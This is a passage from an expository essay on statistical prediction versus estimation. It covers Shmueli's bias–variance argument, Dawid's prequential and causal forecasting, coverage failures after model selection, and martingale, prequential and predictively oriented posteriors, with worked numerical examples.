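A theory often concerns things that we can measure only indirectly, such as trust or poverty. It might state that one of these affects another in a certain way, which Shmueli writes as a function F. Researchers choose measurements that stand for the two things and fit a statistical function f to them. In explanatory modelling, they use the data to learn f, which has to resemble F closely enough for them to draw conclusions about the theory from the estimates. In predictive modelling, they use f only to forecast the measurements.

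The two kinds of modeller also treat errors differently. Under squared error, the expected loss on a new observation is

noise variance + bias² + variance of the estimate.

Bias is the systematic error from using the wrong form of model, and the last term is the error from estimating the model with limited data. An explanatory modeller concentrates on reducing bias so that the model represents the theory accurately. A predictive modeller wants the smallest total error and will accept some bias if doing so reduces the variance by more, which is why a false model can forecast better than a true one.

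Shmueli's account also shows a weakness in the usual practice of explanation. She conjectures that social scientists almost always test causal theories by fitting models of association, such as regressions, to observational data. They rely on the theory to supply the causal direction, so if the theory is wrong, a precise estimate of the coefficient does not reveal the mistake. Like Geisser, she notes that forecasts are easier to check than explanations.

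For this reason, Shmueli recommends predictive tests even to researchers whose goal is explanation. If a model based on a theory forecasts almost as well as the best black box, further work on the theory may improve our understanding only slightly. If the black box forecasts much better, the theory probably leaves out something important. Few researchers seem to make this comparison. Shmueli and a colleague searched 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in two leading journals on information systems. They found 52 empirical papers that made claims about prediction, but only seven of these built or tested predictive models properly.

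### Two models with the same score

Accurate forecasts may not reveal a causal effect. Suppose, for example, that half of a population take a vitamin, and let X be 1 for those who do and 0 for those who don't. Let Y be 1 if a person is in good health a year later. The probability that Y is 1 is 0.8 when X is 1 and 0.2 when X is 0.

In one model, the vitamin causes the difference. In another, the vitamin does nothing, and both X and Y depend on whether a person is careful about their health. Half the population are careful, and they are exactly the people who take the vitamin. Careful people have an 80% chance of good health, and everyone else has a 20% chance.

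The two models give the same probability to every combination of X and Y:

| | Good health (Y = 1) | Poor health (Y = 0) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Takes the vitamin (X = 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Does not take it (X = 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If we only observe who takes the vitamin and who stays healthy, the models always make the same forecasts. They therefore have the same accumulated loss under any scoring rule, however much of this data we collect. But if we set X to 1 instead of 0, the probability of good health rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in the causal model. In the common-cause model it stays at 0.5, because half the population are careful whatever we do.

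Many other models fit the table just as well. Suppose we gave the vitamin to everyone. The half who already take it would still have an 80% chance of good health, but we cannot learn from the table what would happen to the other half. The overall probability of good health could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. By the same reasoning, if nobody took the vitamin, it could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6. The effect of the vitamin could therefore lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.8, so the table does not even rule out that the vitamin is harmful.

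### Forecasting what an intervention would do

Dawid replies that these models make different forecasts about what would happen if we intervened. His 2004 paper treats a causal model as an ordinary probability model that covers several regimes (different circumstances in which data might arise) and specifies what stays the same across them.

Dawid's example is a patient with a headache who must take aspirin in one regime, must go without it in another, and chooses in a third. Under a simple causal model, the distribution of how long the headache lasts among patients who take aspirin is the same whether or not they had a choice, and likewise among those who don't take it. We can test this by comparing frequencies across the regimes. If they differ, we can look for another variable, such as the severity of the headache, that makes them agree when we compare only patients with the same value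 of it. He calls such a variable a potential confounder.

We can test the two vitamin models in the same way. Suppose we toss a coin to decide whether each of 20 people takes the vitamin, and score each model's forecasts of their health. If the causal model is true, its expected log loss is 0.72 bits per person, compared with 1 bit for the common-cause model. After 20 people, its total loss is lower by 5.6 bits on average, which corresponds to giving the data about 47 times the probability that the common-cause model gives. If the common-cause model is true, its total loss is lower by 6.4 bits on average.

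Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that this is "hypothetical forecasting". He recalled that Judea Pearl, a leading researcher on causality, had complained that Dawid's approach was just statistical prediction, and Dawid agreed that it is. On this view, the effect of 0.6 is the difference between the forecasts for the two treatments.

This is a good answer to the claim that predictivists can't study causes, but it requires the score to come from the right kind of data. Perfectly forecasting what happens to people who choose for themselves does not show what would happen if we chose for them. Before scoring the models, we have to decide which interventions matter, and that depends on which effect we want to know.

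Even experimental data can't answer some causal questions. Suppose an experiment confirms that 80% of people are healthy with the vitamin and 20% without it. The vitamin might help 60% of people and harm nobody, or it might help 64% and harm 4%. Both possibilities give the same two percentages, and we can't observe the same person both with and without the vitamin over the same year.

Dawid regards claims about such differences within one person as metaphysical. He argues that what would have happened to one patient under another treatment is irrelevant to what will happen to the next. This seems right for a doctor who only has to choose the treatment with the better chance of success. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a treatment caused a particular patient's death. Dawid admits that he has no alternative to using some counterfactual construction for such questions.

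Experiments can also be impractical. Cox's question about X-rays concerns a policy that nobody has tried, so there are no outcomes to score a forecast against. We would have to estimate the risk from X-rays using existing data and assume that it would stay the same when doctors used fewer of them. Dawid accepts this use of causal models and describes transferring information from one regime to another as one of their important purposes. But the forecast then depends on the kind of stable quantity that Cox wanted models to estimate, and we cannot tell from forecasts made under the old policy alone whether that quantity is stable.

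## Where good prediction and good estimation come apart

The vitamin example concerned causes. The best method for prediction can also differ from the best method for estimation when nobody is asking about causes, even if we know exactly how the data arose.

### Good forecasts from a bad estimate

Suppose a laboratory measures a quantity μ repeatedly with one instrument. The instrument has a fixed error X₀, and each reading also contains fresh noise, so reading t is

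Yₜ = μ + X₀ + Xₜ.

X₀ and the noise terms are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The laboratory doesn't know that the true value of μ is 0 or that the instrument has an error. It models the readings as independent, with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and estimates that mean by their average. Skouras and Dawid used this example, without the laboratory, in a 2000 report on misspecified models, and Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues work through it in *Prequential posteriors* (2025).

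As the noise averages out, the average reading converges to X₀, not 0. After 100 readings, the usual 95% interval extends 0.196 on either side of the average. If many laboratories did this with different instruments, only 15% of their intervals would contain the true value. After 10,000 readings each, only 1.6% would, because the intervals narrow around the wrong number.

But the forecasts are almost as good as possible. Someone who knew the true distribution would calculate from n readings with average ȳ that X₀ has a mean of nȳ/(n + 1) and a variance of 1/(n + 1). The next reading adds noise with variance 1, so the correct forecast has the same mean and a variance of 1 + 1/(n + 1). When n is 100, the mean is 100/101 of the average and the variance is 1.0099. The laboratory's forecast has a mean of ȳ and a variance of 1. Its expected squared error is 1.01, compared with a minimum of 1.0099.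 Someone who knew that μ was 0 and always forecast 0 would have an expected squared error of 2.

To forecast the instrument's next reading, we only need the sum μ + X₀, which we can learn from its past readings. To learn μ, we would have to separate it from X₀, and we can't do that with only one draw of X₀ from one instrument, even if our model is correct. The average of 1,000 readings from one instrument has a variance of 1.001, compared with 0.101 for the average of 100 readings from each of ten instruments. The laboratory needs more instruments to estimate μ well, but it could not discover this by checking its forecasts for the first one.

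Dawid gives a more general version, in which every measurement has mean μ and variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The instrument is the case σ² = 2 and ρ = 1/2. We can split each measurement into a shared part with variance ρσ² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². After n measurements, the remaining variance of the shared part is

1 ÷ [1/(ρσ²) + n/((1 − ρ)σ²)] = ρ(1 − ρ)σ² / [nρ + (1 − ρ)].

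Adding the variance of the next separate part gives the variance of the correct forecast:

(1 − ρ)σ² + ρ(1 − ρ)σ² / [nρ + (1 − ρ)].

For the instrument after 100 readings, this is again 1.0099. (Dawid's slides omit the factor ρ(1 − ρ) from the last term.)

Here the model allows for the correlation, so it includes the true distribution, but maximum likelihood still gets all three parameters wrong. The estimated mean does not converge to μ, the estimated variance approaches 1 instead of 2, and the estimate of ρ is always 0. The fitted mean absorbs the part that all the observations share, so no sign of correlation is left in the data. The forecasts still approach the correct ones.

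### Consistency without a true parameter

Skouras and Dawid responded by changing the value that an estimator should converge to. The usual target is the value with the smallest expected loss over all the sequences that might have occurred. For the instrument, forecasting a constant θ has an expected squared error of 2 + θ², so the usual target is 0.

They instead consider the observed history. At each step, they take the expected loss given everything that came before, then average over the steps. Once X₀ is known from the readings, the expected loss is 1 + (X₀ − θ)², which is smallest at θ = X₀. An estimator is consistent in this sense if its distance from the best value for the observed history tends to zero. The average reading is consistent in this sense, though not in the usual one.

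The target now depends on the data, since another instrument would have another X₀. Dawid and Tewari (2020), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, explain that this can happen when the effects of early events never fade, or fade too slowly. The best value may also keep changing. Dawid states in his slides that the maximum likelihood estimate still tracks it, whatever distribution produced the data. Sinha Roy and colleagues give conditions for results of this kind, including limits on the size of the losses and on how abruptly they change with the parameter. These conditions don't require the observations to be independent or the process to be stable over time.

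This definition is sensible for someone who only wants forecasts. Sinha Roy and colleagues apply it to neural networks that forecast the weather, where nobody needs to know the true value of a weight.

Even the best predictor for the observed history can be impossible to learn. Suppose a forecaster has to classify numbers as high or low, and an unknown cut-off separates the two. If the numbers are independent draws from one distribution, the forecaster can learn the cut-off. But suppose each new number falls halfway between the highest known low number and the lowest known high one, and a list fixed in advance determines its class. A forecaster who hasn't seen the list could be wrong half the time, however long the sequence, even though a single cut-off classifies every number correctly. Dawid and Tewari prove that we can learn a family of rules under every random process only if we can also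 learn it in this kind of worst case.

Van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, found in experiments that Bayesian inference can be inconsistent even for simple linear regression when the model assumes constant noise variance but the actual variance changes.

The new definition does not help the laboratory, which wanted to know μ. Economists have a similar problem with the pseudo-true value, the parameter value at which a false model comes closest to the data's distribution. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2024) concludes that such values matter for decisions only in special cases. The paper offers intervals whose coverage, the probability that they contain the true parameter, is correct on average, however wrong the model is. Coverage could still be poor in a particular application.

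### Leaving out a real effect

In the instrument example, a false model forecast almost as well as the true one. A false model can also forecast better than a true model whose parameters have to be estimated. Suppose Y = bx + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and x² averages 1. Leaving out x and always forecasting 0 adds b² to the expected squared error, while estimating b from n observations adds about 1/n, so the false model forecasts better when b² is less than about 1/n.

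With b = 0.1 and 25 observations, leaving x out adds 0.01 to the expected squared forecast error, while estimating its effect adds 0.04. As in the earlier example with a true mean of 0.1, the false model, which omits x, forecasts better until there are 100 observations. A study would need about 785 observations to have an 80% chance of finding the effect significant at the 5% level. Between 100 and 785 observations, a forecaster should usually keep x even though its effect might well not be statistically significant.

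This is a simple case of the trade-off between bias and variance that Shmueli describes. She also gives a general condition for when leaving out variables improves forecasts. If we leave out one variable with effect b, whose correlation with the variable we keep is r, the condition is

nb²(1 − r²) < σ²,

where σ² is the noise variance and both variables have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Leaving the variable out is therefore more likely to help when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the effect is small, or the two variables are closely correlated. Shmueli quotes a warning from Hagerty and Srinivasan that we should not conclude that the model with the better forecasts is "truer".

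However, if we judge an estimate by its squared error, the smaller model gives both the better forecast and the better point estimate of b. Leaving out x amounts to estimating b as 0, which has a squared error of 0.01, while the least-squares estimate has an expected squared error of 0.04.

The conflict appears when we combine studies. Suppose 400 laboratories each collect 25 observations. If they all report the least-squares estimate, the average of their reports has a standard error of 0.01, small enough to show that b is about 0.1. If they all leave out x, there is nothing to average. If each uses AIC to decide whether to keep x, about a fifth will keep it, and those estimates will average 0.29, almost three times the true effect. Counting the other laboratories' estimates as 0 brings the average down to 0.06, which is too low. Each laboratory can have a good reason for leaving out x,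 but together they lose information that someone estimating b would need.

Leaving out one variable can also change the apparent effect of another. Suppose x₁ has no effect on Y, x₂ has an effect of 0.4, and their correlation is 0.9. With 25 observations and a noise variance of 1, nb²(1 − r²) is 0.76, so leaving out x₂ improves the forecasts. But the estimated effect of x₁ is then 0.36 on average, because it includes part of the effect of x₂. This is harmless as long as the two variables continue to move together, but it would mislead anyone who planned to change x₁ alone.

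### Intervals after choosing a model

People often choose a model by its predictive score and then calculate intervals for its parameters as if they had chosen the model in advance. A simpler example shows the problem. Suppose we test 20 equally good drugs, pick the one with the best result, and calculate an ordinary 90% interval for its effect. The interval misses the true effect if the best result is more than 1.64 standard errors too high, and each drug has a 5% chance of such a result. The coverage is therefore about 0.95²⁰, or 36%, instead of 90%. García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, plots how the coverage falls as the number of candidates grows.

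Something similar happens when we choose variables. Suppose

Y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + noise,

where the noise variance is 1 and the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.9. We have 100 observations and want a 95% interval for b₁. We use AIC to decide whether to keep x₂, and then calculate the ordinary interval from the chosen model.

If b₂ is 0.31, AIC leaves out x₂ 52% of the time. When it does, the estimate of b₁ is too high by 0.28 on average, but the nominal 95% interval extends only 0.20 either side of the estimate, so it contains b₁ just 20% of the time. When AIC keeps x₂, the interval contains b₁ 94% of the time. Overall, it contains b₁ 56% of the time.

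The two models predict almost equally well. On new data at the same inputs, the expected squared error is 1.020 with x₂ and 1.028 without it.

Leeb, Pötscher and Ewald (2014), in *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection*, report the same minimum coverage, about 56%, for a choice between two models. Breiman called inference that ignores the selection step "a quiet scandal", and Kabaila and Giri (2007), in *Upper Bounds on the Minimum Coverage Probability of Confidence Intervals in Regression*, show that the problem is general. Their upper limits on the minimum coverage apply to selection by AIC, BIC, significance tests and two other common criteria. The limits fall as the estimate we care about becomes more closely correlated with the estimate of a coefficient we might drop. As this correlation approaches one, the limit for a 95% interval after AIC falls to about 11% in large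 samples. They also prove that the minimum coverage is no higher when several variables are in doubt than when only one of them is.

### Why more data is not enough

It might seem that a selection-consistent method would solve the problem once there is enough data. Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, call this a myth. The table shows the lowest coverage of the 95% interval for b₁ in the example above, over all values of b₂:

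| Observations | After AIC | After BIC |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 56% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 56% | 4% |

BIC is selection-consistent, but its worst coverage is lower than AIC's and keeps falling as the sample grows, because its penalty grows too. Choosing by accumulated log loss has much the same effect, so Dawid's method has the same problem if we use it to choose a model for estimating b₁.

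For any fixed b₂, the coverage after BIC eventually approaches 95%. But the values of b₂ that give poor coverage move closer to zero as the sample grows, as in Yang's theorem. With a million observations, coverage is worst when b₂ is about 0.005. A researcher who knew that b₂ was either zero or much larger than this could rely on BIC, but few researchers know this about b₂.

We cannot correct the interval by calculating its actual coverage, because the coverage depends on the unknown b₂. In the example with 100 observations and AIC, coverage is 91% if b₂ is 0 and 56% if b₂ is 0.31. The estimate of b₂ has a standard error of 0.23, so the data cannot reliably distinguish these cases. More data would make the estimate more precise, but the values of b₂ that give poor coverage would move closer to zero by the same proportion.

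*Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (Leeb and Pötscher, 2007) proves that no method can estimate the distribution of an estimate after model selection with reasonable accuracy for all parameter values at once, however large the sample. *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?* reaches the same conclusion for the distribution given which model we selected. We therefore cannot reliably estimate how far the ordinary intervals are wrong, though these results do not rule out valid ones.

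### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to keep x₂ in the model regardless of the data. The interval for b₁ then has the correct coverage, but because b₂ is unknown and must also be estimated, it extends 0.45 either side of the estimate, more than twice as far as without x₂.

Another approach is to choose the model with half of the data and calculate the interval from the other half. This prevents the same chance fluctuations from affecting both steps, but it does not remove the error from leaving out x₂. If we leave it out and use 50 fresh observations, the interval for b₁ still misses the true value about half the time.

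Leeb and colleagues mention that we can also widen the interval until its worst-case coverage is 95%. The right width depends on the selection method, and calculating it can be cumbersome when there are many candidate models.

In 2013, Berk and colleagues proposed a different remedy called PoSI (post-selection inference). It widens the intervals so that, with 95% probability, they cover the coefficients of every candidate model at once. The intervals are then valid however we choose the model, even if we deliberately pick the one with the most impressive result. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. A simpler and more cautious alternative to PoSI, based on Scheffé's method, extends 2.45 standard errors for two variables and 5.60 for twenty, if we know the noise variance. PoSI intervals are no wider than the Scheffé intervals.

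PoSI also changes the target. If we leave out x₂, the interval is meant to contain b₁ + 0.9b₂ instead of b₁. This is the coefficient that gives the best predictions from x₁ alone. For this target, Leeb and colleagues found a minimum coverage of 96% for PoSI and 91% for the ordinary interval, so ignoring the selection step did little harm. When the target was the true parameter, PoSI's coverage fell to 62%, only slightly better than the ordinary interval's 56%.

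Skouras and Dawid's definition of consistency uses the same idea. In both cases, we get a guarantee by replacing the true parameter with the value that predicts best. This is reasonable if no correct model is available, as Berk and colleagues argued. But what the target means then depends on the variables we select, so two analysts who use AIC and BIC on the same data may be estimating different quantities. Leeb and colleagues write that "at least one author" of their paper considers the merits of this target debatable.

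*Uniformly Valid Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection*, by Bachoc, Preinerstorfer and Steinberger, extends the approach to candidate models that are all false. The guarantee holds for large samples and any selection method, but again only for a target that depends on the model. Coverage can still be poor in small samples. *Valid confidence intervals for post-model-selection predictors* (2014) tested intervals for forecasts with 20 observations, after the lasso, a regression method that sets some coefficients to exactly zero, had selected a model. On one data set, the minimum coverage was 18% for the ordinary interval and 48% for one of the corrected intervals.

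Someone who only wants forecasts can avoid most of these difficulties by scoring the whole procedure, including the selection step, on new data. If choosing a model makes the forecasts worse, the score will show it. We can't check an interval for b₁ this way, because we never observe b₁.

### When the two goals agree

Prediction and estimation lead to the same answer in the long run if the model is correct and the data can distinguish its parameter values. Under log loss, the true value then gives the best forecasts, and no other value does as well indefinitely. Sinha Roy and colleagues point out that their result then reduces to the familiar one that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true parameter.

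The second condition requires that a single sequence of data be enough to tell the parameter values apart. This is stronger than the usual definition of identifiability, which requires only that different values give different distributions for the data. In the instrument example, μ is identifiable in the usual sense, because changing it shifts the distribution of every reading. But we see only one sequence of readings from the instrument, and even an endless sequence would not reveal μ.

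If measurements are independent and have mean μ, their average converges to μ whether or not the errors are normal. A normal model can therefore estimate μ correctly even if it gives the wrong chance of extreme readings. The laboratory made a more damaging mistake by treating readings with a shared error as independent.

We also need enough data to detect the effects that matter. In the example with two variables, if b₂ is 0.31 and we have 1,000 observations instead of 100, AIC leaves out x₂ only 0.2% of the time, and the interval for b₁ is back to 95% coverage. After selection by BIC, coverage is 92%. But if b₂ were 0.031, we would need 100,000 observations to do as well with AIC, and even more with BIC. We therefore can't judge from the sample size alone whether we have enough data, because that also depends on b₂, which we don't know.

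## Recovering parameter inference from predictions

Some Bayesians argue that a forecaster has already done the estimation, though the examples so far treat the two as separate tasks. If we know how someone would forecast every future observation, we can work out what they believe about a long-run frequency or average, and how uncertain they are about it. The idea goes back to de Finetti, and statisticians have recently turned it into practical methods.

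### The prior behind Laplace's rule

De Finetti proved that exchangeable forecasts of coin tosses are an average over θ, weighted by some distribution F. His theorem also implies that the forecaster must be certain that the frequency of heads will settle to a limit (Fortini and Petrone, 2024, *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*). This limit is θ, and F is the forecaster's distribution for it before seeing any tosses. The parameter is therefore a property of the tosses, although we would need infinitely many of them to learn it exactly.

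We can find F for Laplace's rule by direct calculation. The rule gives a particular sequence with k heads in n tosses a probability of k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/[k!(n − k)!] such sequences, so the probability of getting k heads in any order is

n!/[k!(n − k)!] × k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1).

Every number of heads from 0 to n is therefore equally likely. With ten tosses, each of the frequencies 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 has probability 1/11. As n grows, these frequencies fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so F is uniform. Someone who uses Laplace's rule without thinking about priors still has a uniform prior for the limiting frequency.

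The forecasts converge to the same limit as the frequency of heads. Fortini and Petrone therefore interpret the posterior as uncertainty about that limit. After HHTHHHHTHH, the posterior density is proportional to θ⁸(1 − θ)². Its mean is 0.75, which is also the forecast probability of heads on the next toss. The limit lies between 0.48 and 0.94 with 95% probability, and above 1/2 with 96.7% probability.

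Other forecasting rules imply other priors. Persi Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker proved that if the forecast for an exchangeable sequence of tosses is always a linear function of the frequency so far, the prior F must be a beta distribution, with a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. Laplace's rule is the case a = b = 1.

Some rules have no such prior. Suppose a forecaster gives the first toss a 50% chance of heads, and the second a 90% chance after a head and 50% after a tail. Heads then tails has probability 5%, but tails then heads has probability 25%, so the forecasts are not exchangeable. Exchangeability is also a judgement about what the order of the data can teach us, rather than a physical fact. When we draw balls from an urn, its composition is fixed, and nobody picked it at random from our prior.

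### Simulating the missing data

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, turn this interpretation into an algorithm. They argue that we are uncertain about a parameter only because we have not seen all the data, so we should simulate the rest:

1. Draw an imaginary observation from the forecast for the next one.
2. Add it to the data and update the forecast.
3. Repeat until more observations would hardly change the quantity of interest.
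4. Calculate that quantity from the real and imaginary data together.
5. Return to the real data and repeat the whole process many times.

The distribution of the results is called the martingale posterior. For the ten coin tosses, Laplace's rule gives the first imaginary toss a 9/12 chance of heads. The chance of heads on the next toss is 10/13 if the first lands heads and 9/13 if it lands tails. In each run, the frequency of heads settles near a different value, and the values from many runs follow the posterior described above.

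Fong and colleagues also give an example with ten measurements, which have a variance of 1 and an unknown mean. With a standard normal prior, the posterior for the mean has a mean of 1.84 and a variance of 1/11. To get the same answer by simulation, we draw each new measurement from the Bayesian forecast and recalculate the posterior mean. After m measurements, the next one changes the posterior mean by a random amount with variance

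1/[(m + 1)(m + 2)] = 1/(m + 1) − 1/(m + 2).

These changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Starting from m = 10, nearly all the terms in the sum cancel, leaving a total of 1/11, which is exactly the posterior variance. Fong and colleagues stopped after 1,000 imaginary measurements, when the total had reached 98.9% of the posterior variance.

The mathematician Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that this agreement holds generally: under mild conditions, simulating from ordinary Bayesian forecasts gives the ordinary posterior. The new step is to use forecasts that do not come from a prior. The simplest version is the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. Suppose three patients waited 2, 3 and 7 hours, and we want the long-run average wait. We forecast that the next wait will be one of these three values, with equal chances. If we draw a 7, the data become 2, 3, 7 and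 7, so the next draw has a 1/2 chance of being 7. Over many runs, the long-run average has a mean of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 1.08 hours.

Bradley Efron's better-known bootstrap draws three values from the original data without updating the forecast. The standard deviation of their average is 1.25, which estimates how much the average would vary between samples of three patients. The Bayesian version keeps the sample fixed and simulates what the remaining patients might be like.

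The Bayesian bootstrap assumes no particular shape for the distribution of waits, but it gives a wait of 4 hours zero probability because nobody in the sample waited exactly 4 hours. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Posterior Inference via Hill's Prediction Model*, use Hill's rule, which avoids this. If we know that no wait exceeds 10 hours, the three observations leave four gaps: 0 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 7 and 7 to 10. Under Hill's rule, the next wait has a probability of 1/4 of falling in each gap, spread evenly within the gap. The equal probabilities make sense because, if the four waits are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the fourth is equally likely to be the shortest, second shortest, third shortest or longest.

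The quantity of interest does not need to be a parameter of any model. For example, we could calculate the median wait from the same simulated data. If the population is finite, such as a batch of 1,000 parts of which we have tested 100, we simulate only the other 900.

Fong and colleagues start from one-step forecasts, as Dawid did, but use them to learn about parameters.

### Why the forecasts must not drift

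The simulation does not work with every forecasting rule. Fong and colleagues require that the forecasts converge, so that there is a limit to be uncertain about. They also require that the simulation leave the forecast unchanged on average, because imaginary data contain no new information. Both conditions hold if the forecasts form a martingale, which means that the expected value of the next forecast always equals the current one. For Laplace's rule, let p = (k + 1)/(n + 2) be the current forecast. The next toss adds a head with probability p, so the next forecast has an expected value of

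(k + 1 + p)/(n + 3) = [p(n + 2) + p]/(n + 3) = p.

An equivalent condition is that, given the data so far, the forecaster makes the same forecast for every future observation. Exchangeable forecasts always satisfy this condition. Someone who expects more rain in winter than in summer violates it, although Dawid's method might give that person an excellent score. Fong and colleagues developed their method for data without this kind of time pattern. According to *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026), others have since extended the method to time series and other problems.

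Forecasts can satisfy the condition and still be poor. A forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 1/2 satisfies it, and the simulation always produces a limiting frequency of 1/2, even if the real data are 1,000 heads in a row. The width of the posterior depends on how strongly the forecasts respond to simulated data. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, this forecaster and Laplace's rule both give the next toss a 1/2 chance of heads, but the posterior standard deviation is zero for this forecaster and 0.049 for Laplace's rule.

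The two posteriors differ because the forecasters would make different predictions after tosses that have not happened. Dawid's weak prequential principle excludes such hypothetical forecasts when we assess a forecaster, so a good record under it does not guarantee that the posterior has the right width. Fortini and Petrone say that finding conditions under which these intervals have good coverage is an open problem.

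### Allowing a small drift

The martingale condition rules out many common methods, including some plug-in forecasts. Suppose measurements have a variance of 1, and we forecast each one with a normal distribution that has the same variance and is centred on the average so far. After ten measurements, our forecast for the 11th has a variance of 1. The 11th measurement will then shift the average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1/11, so our present forecast for the 12th should have a variance of 1 + 1/121. This differs from the variance for the 11th, which breaks the condition.

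Battiston and Cappello (2026), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, show that forecasts still converge, and observations far in the future are approximately exchangeable, if small violations shrink fast enough. After n observations, let ξₙ be an upper bound on the difference between the probabilities that we give to any event for the next observation and for the one after it. The result holds if the sum of all the ξₙ has a finite expected value. In the example, ξₙ can be 1.5/(n + 1)², which has a finite sum. Bounds that shrank only as fast as 1/n would not meet this condition, because their sum is infinite.

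Bissiri and colleagues use the same plug-in forecasts to derive a posterior for the mean. After ten measurements, the posterior variance is 1/11² + 1/12² + 1/13² + ... = 0.095. A Bayesian with a flat prior gets 0.1, so in this case the forecasts give almost the same uncertainty without a prior.

Without the martingale condition, today's forecast may not equal the average of the limiting distributions that the simulation produces. Here today's forecast has a variance of 1, but the average of the limiting distributions has a variance of 1.095. The forecaster's own simulation therefore implies that today's forecast is slightly too narrow. The discrepancy is about 1/n, so it matters little in large samples.

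The relaxed condition also allows kernel forecasts, which pick a past observation at random and add a small random error. Battiston and Cappello prove that the recursive kernel forecasts they study are martingales only if the added error is zero. Their proof for the relaxed condition requires the error to shrink very quickly, for example exponentially, as the data grow. The rates statisticians normally use for kernel estimates are too slow to meet this requirement, though Battiston and Cappello do not claim that the requirement is necessary.

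### Weighting parameters by their forecasts

Martingale posteriors begin with forecasts and may not need a parametric model. Prequential posteriors begin with a model and weight its parameter values by how well they have forecast. Sinha Roy and colleagues define them by

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp[−γL(θ)],

where L(θ) is the accumulated loss from using θ to forecast each observation given the earlier ones. The number γ controls how much the losses count relative to the prior. With log loss in natural units and γ = 1, exp[−L(θ)] is the probability that θ gives to the data, so the formula becomes Bayes' theorem.

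With other losses, the choice of γ matters. For ten tosses with eight heads, the total squared error is 2.5 for θ = 1/2 and 1.6 for θ = 0.8. If the two values of θ are equally likely at first, the odds in favour of 0.8 become 2.5 to 1 when γ = 1, but 90 to 1 when γ = 5. The probability of the data doesn't determine γ as it does with log loss, so the posterior's width depends partly on the analyst's choice.

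Sinha Roy and colleagues wanted a method for neural networks that can simulate tomorrow's weather but can't calculate the probability of an outcome, so they use the energy score, which needs simulations but not probabilities. For a single quantity, the score is twice the average distance between the simulations and the actual outcome, minus the average distance between pairs of simulations. If a network simulates temperatures of 14 and 18 degrees, an outcome of 17 gives a score of 2 × 2 − 4 = 0, and an outcome of 20 gives 2 × 4 − 4 = 4.

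Under their conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution and concentrates on the parameter value with the best one-step forecasts for the observed history. Skouras and Dawid proposed this value as the target for false models. These results do not imply that a 95% posterior interval has 95% coverage.

One experiment used Lorenz 96, a set of equations that imitates the chaotic behaviour of the atmosphere. A network with 4,442 weights forecast eight variables from their previous ten values, and the researchers updated the posterior after every 100 observations. They compared the network with an ensemble Kalman filter, a standard method that tracks a system by running many simulated copies of it. The filter used a common simplification of the true equations. The network forecast poorly at first but overtook the filter as the data accumulated. On a separate series of 2,000 observations,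 the network's forecast error and calibration error both fell towards zero.

The other experiment used real weather data from 128 grid points over Europe. Each day, the network used data from the previous three days to forecast the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. The researchers trained it on data from 1979 to 1998, updating the posterior about once a year, and tested it on 1999 to 2002. Forecast accuracy and calibration improved steadily with more training data.

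These results show that the method can train a forecasting network, but they are weak evidence that it measures uncertainty about the weights well. The Kalman filter's simplified equations kept it from improving, so a flexible network could overtake it without a good posterior. In addition, only 150 settings of the weights represented the posterior, very few for a space with 4,442 dimensions.

### Scoring the average forecast

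Like Bayesian posteriors, martingale and prequential posteriors normally concentrate on a single parameter value as data accumulate, even if the model is false. To avoid this, McLatchie and colleagues propose the predictively oriented posterior, which stays spread out if a mixture of parameter values forecasts better than any single value.

For independent observations, the Bayesian posterior is the distribution Q over parameter values that minimises

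−Σ ∫ ln P(xᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior).

The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty for moving away from the prior. With log loss, the predictively oriented posterior instead minimises

−Σ ln ∫ P(xᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior).

The new method differs from Bayes only in the order of the logarithm and the integral. Bayes scores each parameter value's forecast and then averages the scores, while the new method averages the forecasts and then scores the result.

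Suppose half of a large set of measurements come from a normal distribution with mean 2 and the other half from one with mean −2, both with variance 1. The model assumes a single mean θ and variance 1. If Q puts all its weight on θ = 0, the expected loss is 4.93 bits per measurement under either criterion. If Q puts half its weight on 2 and half on −2, the average of the two losses is 7.82 bits, but the loss of the averaged forecast is 2.96 bits. The Bayesian posterior therefore concentrates on 0, where there are few measurements, while the new method splits its weight between 2 and −2.

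McLatchie and colleagues compared the methods on 5,988 putts by professional golfers, using logistic regression to predict success from distance. The Bayesian posterior and a martingale posterior both concentrated on a single curve. The predictively oriented posterior had two peaks for the effect of distance, which the researchers suggest could reflect two groups of golfers.

The forecasts alone cannot establish this interpretation. A putt either goes in or misses, so the score depends only on the average probability of success at each distance. If one group succeeds 30% of the time from some distance and an equally large group succeeds 70%, the forecast for a putt by an unidentified golfer is 50%, just as it would be if everyone succeeded half the time. The two peaks suggest that a single logistic curve has the wrong shape, but one curve of a different shape, shared by all golfers, could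 fix that just as well as two groups.

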